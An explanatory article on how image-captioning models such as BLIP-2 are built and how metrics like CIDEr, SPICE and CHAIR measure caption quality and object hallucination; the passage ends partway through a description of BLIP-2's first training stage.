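# How captioning models such as BLIP-2 are built and how reliably they describe images

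## What a captioning model does and how its captions are scored

Image captioning means describing an image in text, usually in one sentence such as "a brown dog sleeps on a couch". Captions can describe pictures to blind readers or let people search a photo collection by typing words. Salesforce Research released a captioning system called BLIP-2 in January 2023. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained only a small module between an existing image network and an existing text network, leaving both networks unchanged.

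BLIP-2 is a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images, usually with text, and produces text. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides VLMs into three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model writes the text, and a connector carries information from the encoder to the language model. In BLIP-2, the connector is the small trained module.

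### From pixels to words

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes a sequence as input. At each layer it recomputes every element as a weighted mixture of all the elements, so the work grows with the square of the sequence's length. Treating each pixel of an image as an element would take a lot of computation, because even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. An image of height *H* and width *W*, cut into patches *P* pixels on a side, gives *HW/P*² patches, so the small image with 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196.

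The encoder flattens each patch into a list of colour values and multiplies it by a trained matrix to get a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). It adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, then passes the sequence through its transformer layers. The output is one vector per patch, and each vector now also carries information from the rest of the image. The encoders in BLIP-2 use 14-pixel patches, which gives 256 patch vectors plus one for the image as a whole. In the smaller of the two encoders that Li and colleagues tried, each of the 257 vectors holds 1,024 numbers.

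A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. For "a dog sleeps", that is the probability of "a" as the first word, times the probability of "dog" after "a", times the probability of "sleeps" after "a dog".

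A vision-language model (VLM) gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the image and the preceding tokens. To write a caption, the program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats until the model produces an end marker. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in captions people wrote. BLIP-2 receives the image as a few vectors, called visual tokens, placed before the text in positions that words would otherwise occupy.

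Any word in a caption can therefore come from the picture or from common patterns in written English. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai and colleagues (2021) give an example from COCO, the main captioning dataset. Three of the four captioning models they tested described a photograph as a plate of pasta and broccoli on a table. The photograph shows the food but no table, and Kasai and colleagues attribute the mistake to the language model.

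Training networks of this size from scratch takes more data than is available for any one task. Developers therefore pre-train a network on a very large general collection, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller collection made for the task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after pre-training on 1.3 million labelled photographs, their "Large" model did worse than their smaller "Base" model, and that the full benefit of size appeared only with 303 million images.

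Zero-shot testing measures a model on a task or dataset for which it had no training examples. The label needs some care because pre-training collections are large enough to include a benchmark. Li and colleagues pre-trained BLIP-2 on 129 million images, including some from COCO.

The image encoders in BLIP-2 come from CLIP and a close relative, EVA-CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each output a single vector. Training takes a batch of *N* image-text pairs and compares every image with every text by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.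 Training raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had over a billion false pairs.

CLIP's developers first tried to make the model predict the exact words of each text, as a captioner does, but found that training it to match images with texts was far more efficient. CLIP can sort images into categories zero-shot by comparing each image with a short text naming each category and picking the closest. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, it was as accurate as ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples ResNet-50 was trained on.

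### COCO Captions and nocaps

Most published scores for one-sentence captions are measured on two datasets. For the larger one, described in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to describe photographs from Flickr. The photographs had been found by searching for the 80 kinds of object listed in the earlier COCO image collection. The workers wrote five captions for each of 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images, about 616,000 in all. The organisers kept the captions for another 40,775 test images private, but many researchers instead test on 5,000 of the images whose captions are public.

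The instructions shaped what counts as a good caption. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details, and avoid proper names and guesses about what happened before or after. The captions averaged about ten words. Five people following these rules still write different sentences. Chen and colleagues found that writers almost always mention an elephant if there is one, but use adjectives like "bright" inconsistently.

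COCO covers only 80 object types, so a model trained on its captions can describe dogs and umbrellas but not accordions or dolphins, as Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) point out in *nocaps*. Their dataset has 15,100 images and 166,100 captions, and nearly 400 of its object classes are rare or absent in COCO's captions. People wrote eleven captions for each image. Ten are references against which a model's caption is scored, and the eleventh is scored as if a model had written it, to represent human performance.

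Agrawal and colleagues split the nocaps images into in-domain (only objects familiar from COCO), near-domain (a mixture) and out-of-domain (only unfamiliar objects). A captioner of the time, trained on COCO alone, scored 74.3 on the CIDEr measure on in-domain test images and 30.1 on out-of-domain ones. It described a dolphin as a bird on the ocean. People also had trouble. In a pilot study, one worker called a red panda a brown rodent, so the final interface gave the human writers a list of the objects present, which the models did not get.

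### Measuring likeness to what people wrote

BLEU, which captioning researchers borrowed from machine translation, measures what share of a caption's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) also occur in the references. It combines the shares for runs of one to four words and lowers the score of captions that are too short.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed a score specifically for captions. They had noticed that the description people like best is often not the one that most resembles what people usually write, and they chose to measure the resemblance. CIDEr first reduces words to their stems, so that "sleeps" and "sleeping" match. Each n-gram *k* in a sentence *s* then gets a weight:

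$$g_k(s)=\frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\,\log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

Here *h<sub>k</sub>(s)* is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence, |*I*| is the number of images in the dataset, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of images with that n-gram in at least one reference. A phrase that turns up for every image gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. For each length *n*, the weights of a sentence form a vector *g<sup>n</sup>*, and the score is the cosine similarity between the candidate caption *c* and each of the *m* references *s<sub>j</sub>*, averaged:

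$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{CIDEr}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\mathrm{CIDEr}_n$$

Suppose a photograph shows a brown puppy asleep on a couch and no other animals. Its two reference captions are "a dog sleeps on a couch" and "a brown dog sleeps on a couch". One model generates the false caption "a dog sleeps on a couch beside a cat", and another generates the true caption "a puppy naps on the sofa".

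Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images. "A", "on" and "the" appear in the references for every image, so their weight is 0. "Dog" and "cat" each appear in the references for 100 images, and every other word appears in those for 10. With base-10 logarithms, "dog" and "cat" have a weight of 1 and the remaining words have a weight of 2. These weights leave out the fraction in front of the logarithm, which is the same for all words that occur once in a sentence and cancels in the cosine. For simplicity, assume that all phrases of two to four words are equally rare.

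For single words, the caption with the cat has the weights dog 1, sleeps 2, couch 2, beside 2, cat 1, and so a length of √14. The shorter reference has dog 1, sleeps 2, couch 2, and a length of 3. Their dot product is 9, which gives a cosine of 9/(3√14), or 0.80. The other cosines follow in the same way:

| Length of phrase | Cosine with "a dog sleeps on a couch" | Cosine with "a brown dog sleeps on a couch" | Average |
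|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 2 words | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 3 words | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 4 words | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The false caption scores 0.65. The true one scores exactly 0 because the only words it shares with the references are "a" and "on", which have zero weight, and it shares no longer phrases with them. Without the invented cat, "a dog sleeps on a couch" would have scored 0.85, which is 0.20 higher. Mentioning a real lamp beside the couch would have lowered the score just as much if "lamp" were as common in the dataset as "cat", because CIDEr doesn't use the image and neither word appears in the references.

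Most captioning papers report CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr that Chen and colleagues adopted for COCO's evaluation server. It drops the stemming, limits the credit for repeated words, lowers the score when the caption's length differs from the reference's, and multiplies the result by 10. The puppy caption would still score zero under CIDEr-D. Authors also tend to multiply the score by 100, so the 0.854 that Chen and colleagues report for human captions appears as 85.4 in the nocaps paper. Scores from different datasets are not comparable, because the number of references and the rarity weights both change.

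*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) introduced a metric meant to avoid relying on shared wording. The paper's example is a pair of COCO captions, one of a girl on a tennis court and one of a giraffe in a field, which n-gram metrics score as similar because both contain "standing on top of a". SPICE breaks each caption into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then scores the overlap with the references by combining precision and recall. It also accepts dictionary synonyms, so "sofa" can match "couch". Across the entries to COCO's 2015 captioning competition, SPICE correlated with human judgments at 0.88, against 0.43 for CIDEr.

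CLIPScore (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) doesn't need reference captions. It runs the image and the caption through CLIP and multiplies the cosine similarity of the two vectors by 2.5, with negative values set to zero. It agreed with human ratings of individual captions better than CIDEr or SPICE did. Its weakness is that a single vector represents the whole image. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) cites work showing that scores of this kind often miss small objects and errors confined to one phrase.

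Hessel and colleagues tested a milder error than confusing a puppy with a cat, using COCO captions with a single noun swapped for a false one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CIDEr gave the true caption the higher score 82.5% of the time with one reference and 90.6% with four, while CLIPScore did so 87.2% of the time with none. Guessing would give 50%. These conditions are favourable because the two captions differ only in the false noun. Newer scores do better on this test. Sarto and colleagues list 96.8% for FLEUR, which takes its rating from a VLM that is given the picture. All of these tests use captions of about ten words, and the older scores become unreliable on long descriptions.

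### Hallucination and omission

A caption can contain a hallucination, which is a claim the image does not support, or an omission, which leaves out something important. Kasai and colleagues graded captions for the two separately on scales of 1 to 5, with precision measuring the accuracy of what a caption says and recall measuring how much of the important content it covers. One of their photographs shows a broken fire hydrant spraying water over a street and making a rainbow. Two machine captions mentioned the hydrant and the water but not the rainbow. Each got 5 for precision and 3 for recall, and their CIDEr scores were 139.2 and 205.2. The human caption included the rainbow and got 5 on both scales, but its CIDEr score was lower, at 120.5.

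Kasai and colleagues would give the extremely vague caption "there is something on something" 5 for precision and 1 for recall, because it contains no errors but tells the reader nothing. The usual way of counting hallucinations also rewards models for mentioning less. CHAIR, the best-known measure of invented objects, can be calculated as the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. If a model lists ten objects in a kitchen and two are not there, its rate is 20%. If it lists only the four most obvious objects, all of them real, its rate falls to zero, even though it now omits four real objects and recognizes the kitchen's contents no better than before.

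*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examines four versions of the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B that researchers had trained to hallucinate less by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Making the original model stop earlier, with no extra training, reproduced much of the improvement in three of the four. The original model's captions also named about half of the COCO object types that the retrained versions missed.

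*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports the same effect during training. When the reward was one overall score, hallucinations fell quickly but missing facts rose substantially. Rewards based on comparing captions claim by claim gave more control. One version kept missing facts low, and another steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in missing facts.

A captioning model that invents fewer details may not have to omit more. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) compares six video captioning models and finds that their rates of omission and factual error are almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with one method of detecting defects and positively correlated (+0.71) with another. Six models is a small sample, and describing video is a different task from describing images. Still, the result fits the idea that the trade-off between omission and error arises mainly when the same model writes more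 or less detailed captions, and that a better model can reduce both.

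## 2015 to 2022: captioners outscored people and still invented objects

Machine captions first beat human ones on the CIDEr metric in 2015, and in 2020 Microsoft announced that its captioner had reached "human parity". But people rated human captions clearly higher than machine captions in 2015 and again in 2021. Over the same years, about one in ten machine captions on COCO mentioned an object that was not in the photograph.

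### Show and Tell and the 2015 COCO challenge

Earlier captioning programs mostly detected objects and fitted their names into sentence templates. Around 2015 several groups replaced this with a design from machine translation, in which one network encodes the input and a second writes the output. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's version. Its encoder is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image and condenses it into a single vector. Its decoder is an LSTM, a network that writes one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. The LSTM receives the image vector once, before the first word. Supplying it again at every word made the captions worse.

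The Google team had already trained the encoder to classify photographs. They kept it frozen at first because training it alongside an untrained LSTM produced noisy updates that permanently damaged it. For the COCO challenge they trained the LSTM alone for 500,000 steps and then both networks together for another 100,000. After the joint training, many captions named colours correctly, such as one beginning "A blue and yellow train". Vinyals and colleagues suspect that features like colour are lost when an encoder is trained only to name objects.

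COCO's organisers ran the challenge in the spring of 2015. Teams sent captions for the private test images to a server that calculated CIDEr and other scores. Human judges then assessed the 15 most promising entries along with captions written by people. Google tied for first place with a team from Microsoft Research.

| | Google's entry | People |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr, five references | 94.3 | 85.4 |
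| BLEU, phrases of up to four words | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Judged as good as or better than a human caption | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Judges took it for a human caption | 31.7% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.84 |
| Detail, 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 3.43 |

Human captions ranked eighth on CIDEr but first on every measure scored by human judges. On one of those measures, judges compared each person's caption with another person's, so human captions scored 63.8% rather than 100%.

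Human captions score low when compared with other people's captions because each writer makes different choices. Chen and colleagues model this with one number, *p*, the probability that a writer uses a particular word when the thing it names is in the picture. If writers choose independently, the probability that none of *k* reference captions contains the word is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If one writer in five would mention a true detail, all five references omit it 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time, and including it then adds nothing to a writer's score. With 40 references per image, the human CIDEr score rose to 91.0, but people still ranked only sixth, because CIDEr averages over the references and a phrase that few of them share adds little to the score.

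A captioner trained to predict human captions tends to use the most common wording. The top caption from the original Show and Tell model appeared word for word in the training captions 80% of the time. Having the program consider fewer candidate sentences lowered this to 60% and also raised its CIDEr score.

### Counting invented objects

CIDEr can score a false caption higher than a true one. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model's caption said she was sitting on a bench, which wasn't there, and scored 0.87. Another model's caption said only that she was talking on a cell phone, and scored 0.54.

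They designed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to count such errors. It has two forms:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIR counts only COCO's 80 object types. A program turns each word of the caption into its singular form and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" becomes "person". It treats "hot dog" as one object so that it doesn't count a dog. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators labelled it in the image or if any reference caption mentions it. With either source alone, the program counted real objects as inventions. The labels cover dining tables, for example, but people also write "table" for a coffee table, and reference captions often leave out objects that the labels include.

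Suppose a model captions four photographs:

| The photograph shows | Caption | Objects counted | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman standing with a phone | "a woman talks on a phone on a bench" | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| A puppy asleep on a couch | "a puppy sleeps on a couch" | dog, couch | none |
| A cat on a bed | "a cat lies on a bed with a laptop and a book" | cat, bed, laptop, book | laptop, book |
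| A dolphin in the open sea | "a dolphin leaps beside a pier" | none | none |

The captions mention nine objects from the list and three of them are invented, so CHAIR-i is 33%. Two of the four captions contain at least one of those three, so CHAIR-s is 50%. The pier is also invented, but it isn't counted because "pier" is not among the 80 types. "Dolphin" is not among them either. If both were, CHAIR-i would be 4/11, or 36%, and CHAIR-s would be 75%. CHAIR also does not count wrong colours, numbers or actions.

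*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses these formulas, but on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. A longer text has more chances to include at least one invented object, so its CHAIR-s is not comparable to that of a ten-word caption.

Rohrbach and colleagues evaluated captioners, all of which wrote with an LSTM, on the 5,000 COCO images that researchers commonly use for testing. FC receives the image once, as Show and Tell does, while LRCN receives it at every word. Att2In, TopDown and TopDown-BB use attention, which weights different parts of the image for each word, and TopDown-BB attends to regions that an object detector picks out. Neural Baby Talk (NBT) takes object names directly from a detector.

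Five of these models came in two versions. One was trained the usual way, by raising the probability of human captions. The other had self-critical training, in which the model writes captions and is rewarded according to their CIDEr scores, so it learns to write captions that score well.

| Model | CIDEr, usual training | CHAIR-s, usual training | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | CHAIR-s, trained on CIDEr |
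|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |
| NBT | 105.1 | 7.4% | – | – |

With the usual training, models that scored higher on CIDEr mostly invented fewer objects. NBT was an exception. It invented the fewest objects despite a middling CIDEr score, perhaps because its detector had been trained on COCO's own object labels. When the three attention models were trained on CIDEr itself, they all gained CIDEr points but invented objects more often, and TopDown had the largest increase in both. Another model was trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, and its CHAIR-s fell from 10.7% to 8.2%.

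Across three models, the correlation between a caption's CIDEr score and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26. When workers rated captions of 500 images, CIDEr combined with CHAIR-s correlated slightly better with their ratings (0.32) than CIDEr alone (0.28).

The researchers also blocked TopDown from naming any listed object that was absent from the image. For a photograph of a bed, the unrestricted model wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", although there was no cat. The restricted model wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it", which was correct but scored lower on CIDEr. The words after an invented object differed from those in the restricted caption 47.3% of the time, and one invented object sometimes led to another, such as a dog followed by a frisbee.

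### Language habit or misrecognition

A captioner might write "fork" because something in the picture looks like a fork, or because "fork" often follows "a plate of food with broccoli and a". To separate the two causes, Rohrbach and colleagues trained an image model to predict which objects were present from the image alone, and a language model to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. In the broccoli example, the language model ranked "fork" first, while the image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, so the error seems to have come from common word sequences.

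They then removed parts of TopDown step by step and compared the errors of the resulting versions. Removing only the attention mechanism raised CHAIR-s from 10.8% to 14.2%. Also removing the features that record where things are in the image raised it to 25.7%. The more objects a version invented, the more its errors resembled the language model's rather than the image model's. During training, errors shifted from resembling the language model's to resembling the image model's. This is a correlation over a handful of related models, and both causes could still contribute to the errors in any single caption.

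The invented objects fit the same explanation. Furniture accounted for 20% to 50% of them, and for nearly every model the most common was the dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". The invented objects came late in the sentence, at about the sixth word of nine. TopDown's CHAIR-s rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on a split of COCO in which the object pairs in the test captions never occur together in the training captions.

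### Microsoft's claim of human parity

When Agrawal and colleagues released nocaps in 2018, they believed it was the only captioning benchmark on which people still beat the best models by automatic scores. On the test images, the human CIDEr score was 85.3 and their best model reached 73.1. The human score on the smaller validation set was 87.1.

Two years later a Microsoft team passed the human score with *VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2020). They pre-trained a transformer on 1.7 million images with lists of object names but no sentences. They hid some of the names and trained the model to fill them in from the image regions and the remaining names. Then they fine-tuned it on COCO captions. The model could therefore learn the word "accordion" from the lists and the form "a person holding a ..." from COCO, and combine them.

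Microsoft published the result on 14 October 2020 under the title *Azure Cognitive Services has achieved human parity in image captioning*. A news article from Microsoft called the captions "more descriptive and accurate" than those people had written for the same images. The company added the model to Seeing AI, its app that describes images to blind people, and said that Word, Outlook and PowerPoint would follow. These are the test scores behind the claim:

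| nocaps test images | VIVO, CIDEr | People, CIDEr | VIVO, SPICE | People, SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects familiar from COCO | 89.0 | 80.6 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Familiar and unfamiliar objects | 87.8 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| Only unfamiliar objects | 80.1 | 91.6 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| All | 86.6 | 85.3 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The model led people by 1.3 CIDEr points overall, but people led by 11.5 points on images with only unfamiliar objects, which nocaps was built to test. People also scored higher on every type of image by SPICE, which compares objects, attributes and relations instead of phrases.

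The lead also depended on training the model directly on the score. VIVO scored 81.5 on the validation images after ordinary fine-tuning. Forcing the names of detected objects into the captions raised this to 85.3, still below the human 87.1. The model passed people, with 88.3, only after self-critical training on CIDEr. The same kind of training had made TopDown invent more objects.

VIVO was much better than earlier captioners at naming unfamiliar objects, scoring 80.1 on them against 30.1 for Agrawal and colleagues' captioner trained on COCO alone. But CIDEr and SPICE compare a caption only with the reference captions, and the judges of 2015 had already preferred human captions that scored lower on CIDEr. A higher CIDEr score than one crowd worker's means that the model's wording was closer to the consensus of ten others, not that its captions were more accurate. Microsoft later reported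 a wider lead for a successor system, 92.5 against 85.3, in its post on *VinVL*.

### Human captions rated by hand

In 2021, Kasai and colleagues had people rate VinVL's captions using a scoring protocol they named THumB. They used 500 COCO test photographs, each with five captions, one written by a person and four by models. Two of the models were the base and large versions of VinVL, and the weakest was Up-Down, the same design as TopDown-BB in the 2018 study. Four of the paper's authors did the rating. They shuffled the captions to hide the sources, and a second rater checked every score. A caption's total score is the average of its precision and recall, minus small penalties for faults such as bad grammar.

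| | People | VinVL-large | Up-Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, 1 to 5 | 4.82 | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Recall, 1 to 5 | 4.35 | 3.97 | 3.50 |
| Total | 4.56 | 4.25 | 3.88 |
| CIDEr | 111.5 | 141.8 | 110.7 |
| SPICE | 23.7 | 26.4 | 21.0 |
| CLIPScore | 0.791 | 0.784 | 0.746 |

The human captions scored 30 CIDEr points below VinVL-large's and almost the same as Up-Down's, which the raters thought were much the worst. The human captions also scored below VinVL-large's on SPICE, although people had outscored the models on SPICE in the nocaps benchmark. On CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image, people scored highest, but the margin was too small to reflect the difference the raters saw. On COCO's public leaderboard, which uses CIDEr, the human captions ranked 250th.

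The gap between people and VinVL-large was wider in recall than in precision. Machines tended to miss whatever made a photograph unusual. One picture shows a man dressing a dummy, and all four machine captions described two men. Another shows a tennis player celebrating in front of a crowd, and three of the four machines wrote "A man holding a tennis racket on a tennis court", which is true but omits the celebration. Such a caption scores well on CIDEr because most of the reference writers also mention the tennis court.

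The raters wrote the scoring rules, and they may sometimes have recognised a human caption by its style or spelling mistakes. This could have widened the gap somewhat but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the raters agreed closely with each other and the 2015 judges had reached the same conclusion about other systems. Human captions had the best precision and the best recall, counting ties, for 327 of the 500 images, compared with 180 for VinVL-large.

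### Invented objects in the pre-trained models of 2022

By 2022, captioners were trained on millions of image-text pairs before being fine-tuned on COCO. Dai, Liu and colleagues (*Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, 2022) calculated CHAIR for several of these models, including BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2. They used one-sentence captions of the standard COCO test images and of the nocaps validation images that show only unfamiliar objects. For nocaps, they extended CHAIR's object list to 139 broad categories.

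| Model | CIDEr on COCO | CHAIR-s on COCO | CHAIR-s on nocaps, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL-base | 129.3 | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| VinVL-base, trained on CIDEr | 140.4 | 10.9% | 32.1% |
| BLIP-large | 136.7 | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| OFA-large | 140.5 | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| OFA-large, trained on CIDEr | 149.5 | 8.1% | 12.4% |

The share of COCO captions that mention an invented object (CHAIR-s) barely changed between 2018 and 2022. It was 8.3% for TopDown-BB and 8.8% for BLIP-large, even though BLIP-large scored 23 points higher on CIDEr. The newer models did better on unfamiliar images, where BLIP and OFA invented objects in about one caption in ten, half as often as VinVL-base.

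Training on CIDEr still did harm, though less to the model with the best pre-training. After this training, VinVL-base invented an object in nearly a third of its captions for unfamiliar images. For a green waste container with a face painted on it, the version without CIDEr training described the face correctly, while the version with it wrote "a picture of a dog". After training on CIDEr, OFA-large invented objects slightly less often on COCO but more often on nocaps.

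Dai and colleagues then built their own captioner from a CLIP image encoder and a text decoder so that they could change one part at a time. Reducing the patch size from 32 to 16 pixels, with an encoder of nearly the same size, cut CHAIR-s on COCO from 17.9% to 14.7%. A larger encoder with 14-pixel patches, the patch size that BLIP-2 uses, reached 11.6%, but that captioner still invented objects in 33.5% of its captions for unfamiliar images.

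Extra pre-training in writing captions made the biggest difference. With three million image-text pairs from the web, the rate on unfamiliar images dropped from 33.5% to 14.5%, and CIDEr rose from 59.8 to 92.1. With short human-written phrases about parts of images, from the Visual Genome dataset, the rate fell to 13.9% but CIDEr rose only to 62.8. Some of this second drop came from captions naming 0.24 fewer objects on average. Extra pre-training in matching whole images with whole texts, as CLIP does, left the rate at 33.8%. A captioner whose encoder matched images and texts well could therefore still need training in describing images.

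## 2021 to 2023: BLIP-2 joins a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model

By 2021, language models with billions of parameters could write fluent text and answer general-knowledge questions, but developers had trained them on text alone. Such a model takes word vectors as input. It can't use an image encoder's vectors, because the two networks learned their representations separately and their vectors may not even have the same length.

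Training the language model further on captioned images would fix the mismatch, but each step would have to update billions of parameters. The model could also lose abilities it had learned from text, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. BLIP-2 drew on three earlier systems. Two kept the language model frozen, and the third improved the training captions.

### Frozen, Flamingo and BLIP

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) introduced Frozen, a system that trains an image encoder to produce input for an unchanged language model. Frozen multiplies the encoder's single vector for an image by a trained matrix and splits the result into two vectors, each the length of the language model's word vectors. These are called a soft prompt because they take the place of words but need not match the vector of any real word.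 During training on three million captioned images, an algorithm works backwards through the language model's layers to calculate how the soft prompt should change to make the correct caption more probable, then updates only the image encoder. Frozen answered 29.5% of the questions in VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs, without training on any of them. A version that received only black images got 26.2%, so most of Frozen's score came from guessing likely answers from the questions alone.

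In *Flamingo*, a second DeepMind team (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) froze an image encoder and a language model of 70 billion parameters, then trained new parts between them and inside the language model. One part, the resampler, reduces the encoder's output to 64 vectors, whatever the size of the image. The team also inserted new layers at every seventh layer of the language model. These layers use cross-attention, which here gives each word a weighted mixture of the 64 image vectors. Each new layer's output is multiplied by tanh(α), and α starts at zero, so at the start of training the model behaves exactly like the original language model. In the largest version, the new parts have 10.2 billion parameters. The team trained them on 2.1 billion image-text pairs, 27 million captioned videos and 43 million web pages, using 1,536 of Google's TPU chips for 15 days.

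Li, Li and colleagues (2022), who later made BLIP-2, worked on the training texts instead in *BLIP*. Web texts often don't describe the images they accompany. One photograph, for example, came with the words "from bridge near my house". The group pre-trained a model and fine-tuned two copies of it on COCO's human captions. One copy, the captioner, writes a new caption for each web image, and for this photograph it wrote "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". The other copy, the filter, discards any web text or new caption that it classifies as not matching the image. The group called this method CapFilt and trained a new model on the remaining texts. They trained BLIP's own small text network along with the image encoder rather than freezing it.

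The Frozen and Flamingo papers both tested whether freezing the language model helps. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained Frozen's language model, its accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 29.5% to 24.0%. They attribute this to the small number of captions compared with the text the language model had learned from. Alayrac and colleagues ran the same test on the smallest Flamingo model, with four worked examples of each task. Accuracy on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 33.7%, but the CIDEr score for COCO captions fell only from 86.5 to 81.2. Captions of everyday scenes probably need less of the knowledge stored in a language model, so freezing matters less for them than for answering questions.

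### From 257 image vectors to 32 visual tokens

BLIP-2's connector is a small transformer called the Q-Former (Querying Transformer). The table shows how one image passes through the version with the smaller encoder, CLIP's ViT-L.

| Stage | Output | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 pixels, 3 colour values each | 150,528 |
| Image encoder | 257 vectors of 1,024 | 263,168 |
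| Q-Former | 32 vectors of 768 | 24,576 |
| Linear layer | 32 vectors of the language model's word length | depends on the language model |

The encoder's output has more numbers than the image, and the Q-Former reduces it to about a tenth of its size. The larger encoder, EVA-CLIP's ViT-g, produces vectors of 1,408 numbers, and the Q-Former reduces its total output to about a fifteenth. Li and colleagues removed each encoder's last layer and used the output of the layer before it, which worked slightly better.

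The Q-Former starts from 32 learned queries, vectors of 768 numbers that belong to the model's parameters. The same 32 vectors serve every image, and they come to hold information about a particular image as they pass through the network. The Q-Former that Li and colleagues released has 12 blocks. In each block, self-attention first lets the queries exchange information with each other, and at the end a feed-forward layer transforms each vector separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and shrinking it back to 768. In every other block, a cross-attention layer between these two steps lets the queries take in information from the image. For a query *q* and image vectors *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>257</sub>, cross-attention computes

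$$u=\sum_{j=1}^{257} a_j\,W_V v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp\!\left(W_Q q\cdot W_K v_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\!\left(W_Q q\cdot W_K v_k/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

The *W*s are trained matrices and *d* is the length of the vectors being compared. The weights *a<sub>j</sub>* add up to 1, so *u* is a weighted average of transformed image vectors, with the most weight on those that best match the query. The layer does this 12 times in parallel with smaller matrices, joins the results and adds them to the query.

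Before training the Q-Former, Li and colleagues copied the parameters of BERT, a text network that Google released in 2018, into its self-attention and feed-forward layers. BERT has no layers for reading images, so the cross-attention layers started from random values.

After the last block, a linear layer (multiplication by one trained matrix) converts the 32 vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors. The resulting visual tokens go in front of the text prompt, and the language model continues from there. It receives nothing else about the image, so if the 32 tokens contain no information about a small object in a corner, the model can mention that object only by guessing.

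### Stage one: training the Q-Former without the language model

The first training stage connects the Q-Former to the image encoder alone and uses image-caption pairs. The Q-Former processes the caption too, with the same self-attention layers it uses for the queries. It has three tasks, each with its own loss, a number that measures how badly the model did and that training reduces. An attention mask, a rule for which elements may draw on which others, differs from task to task:

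| Task | Each query may draw on | Each caption token may draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | all queries | all caption tokens |
| Caption generation | all queries | all queries and earlier caption tokens |
| Matching | all queries and caption tokens | all queries and caption tokens |

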